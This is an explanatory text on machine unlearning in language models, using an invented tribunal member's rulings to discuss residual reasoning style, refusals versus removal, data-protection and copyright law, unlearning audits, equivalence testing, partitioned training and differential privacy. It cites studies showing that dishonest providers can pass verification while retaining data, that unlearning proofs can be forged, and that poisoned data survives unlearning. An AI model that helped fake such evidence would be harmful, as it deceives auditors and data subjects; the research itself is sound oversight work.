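The ratio that Skow and colleagues used for facts would also work for reasoning style. The gap to measure is how much higher a log-probability a model assigns to Brandt's version than to Adler's, averaged over the paired neutral rulings from the membership test. In an invented example, the gap is 7 nats before unlearning, 5 nats after it, and 1 nat in a model retrained without Brandt's rulings. The share remaining is then (5 − 1) / (7 − 1), or 67%, even if the unlearned model can no longer complete any sentence he wrote. None of the unlearning studies described here measured this.

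### Refusal is not removal

A developer can also stop a model from imitating someone without changing what the model has learned. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a method that leaves the base model intact. A detector looks for prompts related to the content to be forgotten, and the system alters the model's internal representation of those prompts to steer its answers away from that content. Skow and colleagues point out that such safeguards offer little protection once users have the weights.

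In July 2026 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT had begun to decline requests to write in the style of famous authors. In *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, Keverenge (2026) asked it to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in the style of Stephen King. The model declined to copy King's voice but produced a version with what it called the hallmarks of his style, including conversational narration and creeping dread. It evidently still had information about how King writes.

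Reports differ on which authors the refusals cover. Keverenge found that ChatGPT would still imitate Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe, and cites an audit from the same month in which it refused to imitate living writers but agreed to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reports refusals for dead authors too, including Agatha Christie. OpenAI may have been changing the rule at the time. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's published guidelines from the previous December contained no such rule for text, and the company did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment. Outsiders therefore cannot say exactly how the refusals work, but a boundary that depends on whether an author is alive looks much more like a policy about names than a change in what the model has learned about prose.

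In an imitation probe, neither a model that refuses nor one that has forgotten would produce anything like Brandt's rulings. Asked to decide a case as he would, the model that has forgotten would still answer, with a generic ruling or one based on what other people have said about him. A refusal also affects only requests that mention him, so any general leaning towards tenants that his rulings produced would remain.

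Even if unlearning actually removes information from a model's weights, a product built around the model may still have access to it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it can remain in the databases a system searches, in cached answers and in the memories of AI agents. A legal assistant that can still look up Brandt's rulings can pick up his reasoning again each time it reads them.

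### What the law covers

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for instance if they withdraw their consent or the organisation used the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Zhang, Lin and colleagues cite this right, and a similar one in California, as a main reason for developing unlearning.

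The regulation does not specify how the right applies to a trained model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely to identify the people in its training data or to let anyone extract their personal data through questions. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order remedies, including deleting the model.

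On this approach, Brandt could reasonably object to a model that strangers could use to learn how he decides cases. His objection to a slight general leaning towards tenants would be much weaker, because nothing in the model's answers would connect that leaning with him.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas behind it. In Scharrenberg and Sun's reading of EU law, protected expression can include narrative voice, characters and the arrangement of a plot, so a text may infringe without sharing a sentence with the original. Exceptions for parody and pastiche limit this protection. Scharrenberg and Sun also describe a Munich court's ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. The court held that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights count as a reproduction. The ruling helps authors whose text a model has memorized, but it does not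 extend to style.

American law is narrower and, as Keverenge notes, generally protects specific expression rather than an abstract writing style. Some scholars want courts to give more weight to how imitation affects authors. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had trained writers and leading AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in short excerpts. The Register's *AI does a better job of ripping off the style of famous authors* reports that readers preferred the AI versions, but only when developers had fine-tuned the models on the author's work. The researchers argue that this finding should affect whether training on books counts as fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence.

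Considering hardship before the lease is a method of deciding cases, so copyright probably does not protect it in the EU or the US. Someone who sells recorded decisions to a developer for fine-tuning is in a better position than Brandt, because the contract can require the developer to remove habits as well as text and specify how the two sides will measure those habits.

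## Can anyone verify that a person's influence is gone?

A developer who tells Brandt that his influence is gone may mean that it carried out a procedure, such as retraining the model without his rulings, or that the model behaves as it would if it had never trained on them. Either claim can be true without the other. The developer could follow an unlearning method exactly and still leave the model with the habit of starting with hardship. Or it could do nothing, and the model might still behave the same way it would have without his rulings, because so many other judges reason as he does.

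Records of the computation can support a claim about procedure, but a claim about the model requires testing the model itself, usually by comparing it with models retrained without the person's data.

### Why the weights are not enough

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an auditor with full access to a model's weights cannot verify from them that a person's influence is gone, because training on different data can produce the same model.

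The simple model used earlier, which averages 100 rulings by Brandt and his colleagues, learned a value of 0.6 for the importance of hardship. A hundred rulings from another tribunal, each with a value of 0.6, would produce the same model, so nobody who sees only the 0.6 can tell whether Brandt's rulings were in the data.

Something similar can happen in a network with millions of weights, though it seems far less likely. Each training step depends only on an average over a small batch of examples, and Thudi and colleagues showed that different batches can have almost the same effect on the weights. An auditor can use a log of the training run to check that a sequence of steps is plausible, but not that the developer took those steps. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny.

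This result means that no one can tell from a single set of weights which training procedure produced it. It does not undermine the counterfactual definition of influence, because that definition compares averages over many runs of a procedure.

Researchers disagree about how much the result matters in practice. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that, for some simple models, data that can replace a deleted example is extremely rare. They proved the same for more complex models under extra assumptions. They argue that a false training log would therefore contain unusual data, which an auditor could in principle detect. This helps only if the auditor can inspect the log, rather than just the weights or the model's chat responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest provider could pass both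 types of verification they studied while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

### Questioning the model

Most outsiders can only run a behavioural audit, which means asking the model questions and examining its answers. This can refute a claim of removal much more easily than confirm one. If the developer claims to have removed a page containing a canary (a planted random string), and the model still ranks that string first among a thousand candidates, the claim is very probably false. Planted data is useful because the tester knows what effect to look for. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) used planted data to show that several practical unlearning methods leave its effects behind.

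Finding no trace of a person's influence is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose an auditor asks a model 300 randomly chosen tenancy questions and sees no trace of Brandt in the answers. The auditor can be 95% confident that the trace appears in fewer than 1% of answers to questions of that kind. The result doesn't apply to questions about debt, questions in Welsh, or a long conversation in which the tenant mentions a sick child only at the end. A reasoning style can appear in any of these, and no finite list of questions covers every such case.

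Even refutation is harder for a reasoning style than for a canary, because the model may have learned the habit from Brandt's clerks. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) draws a related distinction between deleting a record, which removes the influence of a particular training document, and erasing content, which makes it unrecoverable whatever its source. To erase the habit itself, a developer would also have to remove what the model learned from the clerks.

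The same work compares several audits on models with different kinds of planted secret. Each audit missed at least one kind, so passing one is little evidence that a model would pass the others. Like Skow and colleagues, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that forgetting varies with the language of the question.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for information that no longer appears in its answers. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) does this by translating internal activations into words, using released models from eight unlearning methods. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, from tests on invented private facts, that auditors need this kind of access. To check for reasoning style, auditors would also need retrained reference models, as they would with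 any activation probe.

Membership inference is a common choice for these audits, but *SMI* (2026) argues that it is poorly suited to them. A membership test classifies texts as used or unused, whereas an auditor wants to know how much of a text's effect remains. *SMI* instead estimates that proportion directly.

Audits that average over many people can also miss a failure to forget one of them. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), a retrieval system received requests to forget 676 identities, but the researchers made it keep 14. The overall score could not reveal that these remained, because the 662 actual deletions diluted the effect. When the researchers ranked the identities individually, 13 of the 14 kept identities appeared in the top 14. The experiment did not involve style, but a regulator checking hundreds of deletion requests would face the same problem.

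### What the audits of 2026 found

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tried to measure how badly an unlearning method fails. Some methods come with a certificate stating that no outcome is more than e^ε times as probable for the unlearned model as for a retrained one, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance, δ. A small ε means that the two are hard to tell apart. The audit sets a lower limit on ε:

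1. The auditor chooses a random half of a set of candidate batches and adds it to the training data.
2. The developer's algorithm trains a model on this data and then unlearns the added batches.
3. The auditor examines only the unlearned model and guesses which batches it had trained on, abstaining when unsure.
4. After several runs, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into the smallest ε that could plausibly explain it.

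If unlearning works, the guesses should be right about half the time. One of the two datasets was Shakespeare's plays, divided by role. The researchers trained a small network on 300 roles and then made it unlearn 33. The lower bound was 16.06 for a method that only continues training on the retained text, which means some outcome was at least nine million times as probable under one kind of model as under the other. The lower bound was only 0.17 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retained text.

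That low figure does not show that gradient ascent works. On image classifiers, the same approach had bounds of 79.5 and 86. The audit also gave a bound of about zero for one certified method even when the researchers set its certificate to allow an ε of 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The audit can refute a claim of unlearning by finding a high bound, but a low bound may mean only that the auditor guessed poorly.

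The auditor in the Shakespeare experiment was guessing which passages the network had trained on, so the experiment didn't test style, even though it removed whole characters. All the roles also have the same author, so a network that had unlearned Falstaff could still learn Shakespeare's habits from Hamlet.

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets with an audit that needs neither retrained models nor large numbers of comparison models. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) addresses a flaw in how auditors often compare the outputs of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one, counting any statistically clear difference as a failure. Two models retrained honestly on the same data can also differ, for instance because they used different batch sizes, so this test fails models that are safe by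 definition.

In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), Ribero and two collaborators instead tested whether the unlearned model was closer to the retrained model or to the original. This three-sample test correctly passed the retrained models. Among the unlearning methods, it passed one that trains on random labels and failed fine-tuning, pruning and one that dampens selected weights. The researchers used simplified versions of these methods, so the results do not rank them as a company might deploy them.

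The audits agree about some approaches and conflict over others.

| Approach | Ye and colleagues | Sarmasarkar and colleagues, images | Ribero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | Effective | Not audited | Passed |
| Fine-tuning | Effective | Failed (bounds of 81.5 and 84) | Failed |
| Raising the loss on the deleted data | Failed | Failed (bounds of 79.5 and 86) | Not audited |
| Updates based on curvature | Failed | Failed (bounds of 142.5 and 10) | Not audited |

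The pairs of bounds come from two ways of choosing which images to delete. The conflict over fine-tuning may reflect different versions of the method as well as different audits. Either way, a developer that could choose its own auditor might get the verdict it wanted. Curvature-based updates have failed despite their mathematical certificates. The proof for the version that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single minimum, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

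A model can also pass the three-sample test while keeping much of the person's influence. In the invented unlearning example from earlier, the preference for Brandt's reasoning was 7 nats before unlearning and 1 nat in a retrained model. An unlearned model with a preference of 3.9 nats would be closer to the retrained model than to the original, so it would pass on this measure even though 48% of the effect remained.

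### An audit can expose other people

A behavioural audit can also reveal whose data the developer kept. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, considered a model owner who might carry out only part of the unlearning and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the remaining data. Let α be the chance that the auditor accepts incomplete unlearning and α′ the chance that the auditor rejects complete unlearning. Let β be how much the answers help the auditor guess whether a particular retained example is in the training data, from 0 for no help to 1 for certainty. For models with a convex loss, they proved that:

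β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − a remainder

The remainder shrinks as the dataset grows. The number κ is larger when the retained example affects the model in a similar way to the deleted data. In the simulations, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed examples when the deleted data made up at most a tenth of the total. If both error rates are 5%, β is then at least 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Adding noise to the answers does not avoid the trade-off, because the noise also makes the audit less accurate, and the auditor can cancel it out by asking more questions.

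Tang and colleagues observed the same pattern in small neural networks, though they have not proved it there. More information leaked when all the deleted examples belonged to one class. An audit of Brandt's deletion might therefore expose his clerks most, because their rulings are most like his. The clerks might not want a tenants' group or a rival company to learn that a developer had trained on their work.

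None of these audits reports a test of prose or reasoning style. They concern particular examples, and most of the detailed results come from image classifiers or small networks. The PSALM scores described earlier measured literary style after unlearning, but without a properly retrained model for comparison.

### Testing for equivalence

An auditor who has retrained models can use an equivalence test, which is better suited to this question than an ordinary significance test. A significance test assumes there is no difference, so a small, noisy experiment will usually seem to support the developer. An equivalence test instead requires the developer to provide enough evidence to reject the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a chosen tolerance.

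Suppose the parties set a tolerance of two percentage points in how often the model agrees with Brandt's verdicts, and this rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

1. The developer trains 39 models on all the data, each with a different seed, and unlearns Brandt's rulings from every one.
2. It trains another 39 models without his rulings.
3. An auditor puts the same new disputes to all 78 models, without naming Brandt, and records how often each model agrees with him.
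4. The auditor calculates the difference between the two groups' averages and its 90% confidence interval. The unlearning method passes only if the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

The number of models in each arm comes from this formula, where Δ is the tolerance and σ the standard deviation between runs:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (σ / Δ)²

The value 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and the value 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. These figures give n = 2 × 8.57 × 2.25, or about 39. The method would pass if the observed difference were smaller than about 0.9 points.

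| Tolerance | Models per arm, if σ is 0.03 and the true difference is zero |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 155 |
| 0.005 | 617 |

If unlearning leaves a true difference of one point, within the tolerance of two, the auditor would need about 112 models per arm for the same chance of a pass. Both arms include the clerks' rulings, so their shared habits do not count against the developer. But a pass applies only to disputes like those in the test, and someone has to justify the tolerance. A two-point difference might be acceptable to Brandt but still matter to landlords if millions of people asked the model for advice.

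The developer should not save money by training one model and unlearning it 39 times. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for gradient ascent on a simple model, that two models trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially fast during unlearning. After enough steps, they cannot both match the same retrained model, so a method that works on one training run may fail on another.

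The test also assesses a procedure, but a company releases only one of the many models that procedure could produce. Suppose the released model agrees with Brandt four points more often than the retrained models do on average. About 18% of honestly retrained models would be at least that far from the average, so the gap could be due to chance. The auditor also couldn't require every released model to come within two points of the average, because about half of honestly retrained models would fail.

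Outsiders will rarely have even one retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions based on retraining generally can't be audited for this reason, and proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information it should have forgotten. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) changes the unlearning method so that it leaves a signal. An auditor who compares the original and unlearned models can then tell the forgotten texts from the retained ones, while a second component hides the signal from ordinary users. None of the 11 existing methods the paper tested gave auditors such evidence while also doing well on forgetting, general performance and privacy. But because the developer adds the signal on purpose, it is better evidence that unlearning took place than that the model resembles one that never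 saw the texts.

### Partitioned training

Some guarantees do not require knowing what trace to look for. One comes from organising the training data so that the developer can later remove part of it exactly. In the SISA scheme, which Thudi and colleagues describe, the developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers.

If all of Brandt's rulings are in one of 20 equal shards, the developer can delete them by retraining one model in 20, which takes about 5% of the original compute. The other 19 models never trained on those documents, so they cannot have absorbed his wording or his reasoning from them. But if the developer had scattered 600 rulings at random, every shard would almost certainly contain some, and all 20 models would need retraining. To guarantee that a person's influence is gone without retraining every model, the developer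 has to identify who wrote each document before training begins.

The main drawback is lower quality, because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. Every question also has to go to all 20 models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues call exact unlearning largely impractical at scale, because existing schemes either work only for simple models or sacrifice performance to reduce the computation needed for deletion. Tang and colleagues describe a version for language models that trains separate add-ons, similar to those in LoRA, on different parts of the data. To delete a person's data, the developer switches off the affected add-ons and retrains them. This would work for someone who sold recorded decisions for fine-tuning, but it could not remove anything the base model had learned in pretraining.

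The guarantee also depends on how people choose what to delete. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites a finding that SISA's guarantees can fail when requests are adaptive, meaning they depend on how the model has behaved. Contributors' requests may well be adaptive, since many people would ask for deletion only after seeing a model imitate them.

Even a perfect match with a retrained model does not guarantee privacy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that such a match limits the outputs but not what they reveal. It cites a specially constructed task that is safe until people delete data, when a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all the remaining data. Ordinary training may not behave this way, but the example shows that exactly deleting one person's data does not automatically protect everyone else's.

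### Attested training records

Partitioning removes the data, but Brandt also needs proof that the developer used partitioning. The developer can provide this with evidence about the computation that would be hard to fabricate later. It can run training in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that can sign a statement of what it ran. Alternatively, it can produce a cryptographic proof that the computation followed stated rules. If the proof is zero-knowledge, as in *zkUnlearner* (2025), anyone can check it without seeing the training data.

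In a simple version, the developer computes a fingerprint of the full dataset before training, which would reveal any later change to the data. The hardware or the proof then links this fingerprint to the finished weights. An auditor checks that the dataset contains nothing by Brandt and that the weights are those of the model on sale. If the company trained one model with his rulings and another without them, the record would show which one customers were using, whereas a set of answers might not.

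Such a record is evidence only of the procedure the developer followed, and only as far as the auditor can recognise Brandt's work. A search for his name would miss an anonymised ruling, a paraphrase in a textbook, or training data written by another model that had trained on his work. The developer must also create the record during training, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

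Tang and colleagues add that dishonest owners can forge some proofs of unlearning, and that an auditor who receives gradients or weights may be able to reconstruct other people's training examples. *zkUnlearner* proposes defences against two known kinds of forgery. Tang and colleagues think a secure audit will need to combine cryptographic proof with formal privacy protection during both training and unlearning, and they describe building such a system as an open problem.

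### User-level differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from anyone during training. It caps how much each unit of data can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. In the user-level version, the unit is everything one person supplied. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) recommends this version for models trained directly on people's emails, documents or messages, because texts by the same person share features.

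With A, D and C defined as before, the guarantee is that for every set S of possible models:

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D∖C) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D∖C swapped. S can be any set of models, so it could be all those that put hardship first, or all those that share a habit nobody has thought to test for. The guarantee therefore covers reasoning style as fully as text.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on ε. If δ is negligible, including a person's data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as probable when ε is 1, and at most about 2,981 times as probable when ε is 8. Suppose that 10% of models trained without Brandt's rulings would agree with him on more than three quarters of his disputes. Including his rulings could raise that share to at most 27% with an ε of 1, but to almost 100% with an ε of 8.

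The guarantee also limits counterfactual influence. If δ is again negligible, one person's influence on any score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

| ε | Factor, e^ε | Largest possible influence on a score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 |

The developer would need an ε of about 0.04 to guarantee the equivalence test's two-point tolerance on every possible test. A person's actual influence might be far smaller than these worst-case limits, but a developer that advertises an ε of 8 has not shown that it is.

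Many guarantees protect one document instead of one person, and they weaken quickly for anyone with many documents. Removing one of Brandt's rulings could change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k rulings could change it by up to e^(kε). If ε is 1 per document, someone with eight documents has the same protection as a person with a user-level ε of 8. For 600 rulings, the factor could reach e^600, which is no protection. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own guarantee, which covers one prompt.

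Readers of a privacy claim should therefore check the unit it protects as well as ε. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single examples. Industry generally uses user-level protection, but according to the guide, even that can fail when many people supply the same secret. Similarly, a guarantee for Brandt does not limit what a model learns about his habits from his clerks. To cover ten people who reason alike, the developer would have to treat them as one unit or accept a factor of e^(10ε).

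*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, cites research finding that the usual private training method makes language models much less useful as models and datasets grow. In the prompt-level study, the model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the guarantee covered only the model's additional training, not the original pretraining.

User-level protection suits a developer that wants general patterns from millions of people and doesn't need any one person's data. It works much less well for fine-tuning on a few experts. A company that pays Brandt for his recorded decisions wants the model to learn from them, and a small ε would prevent that.
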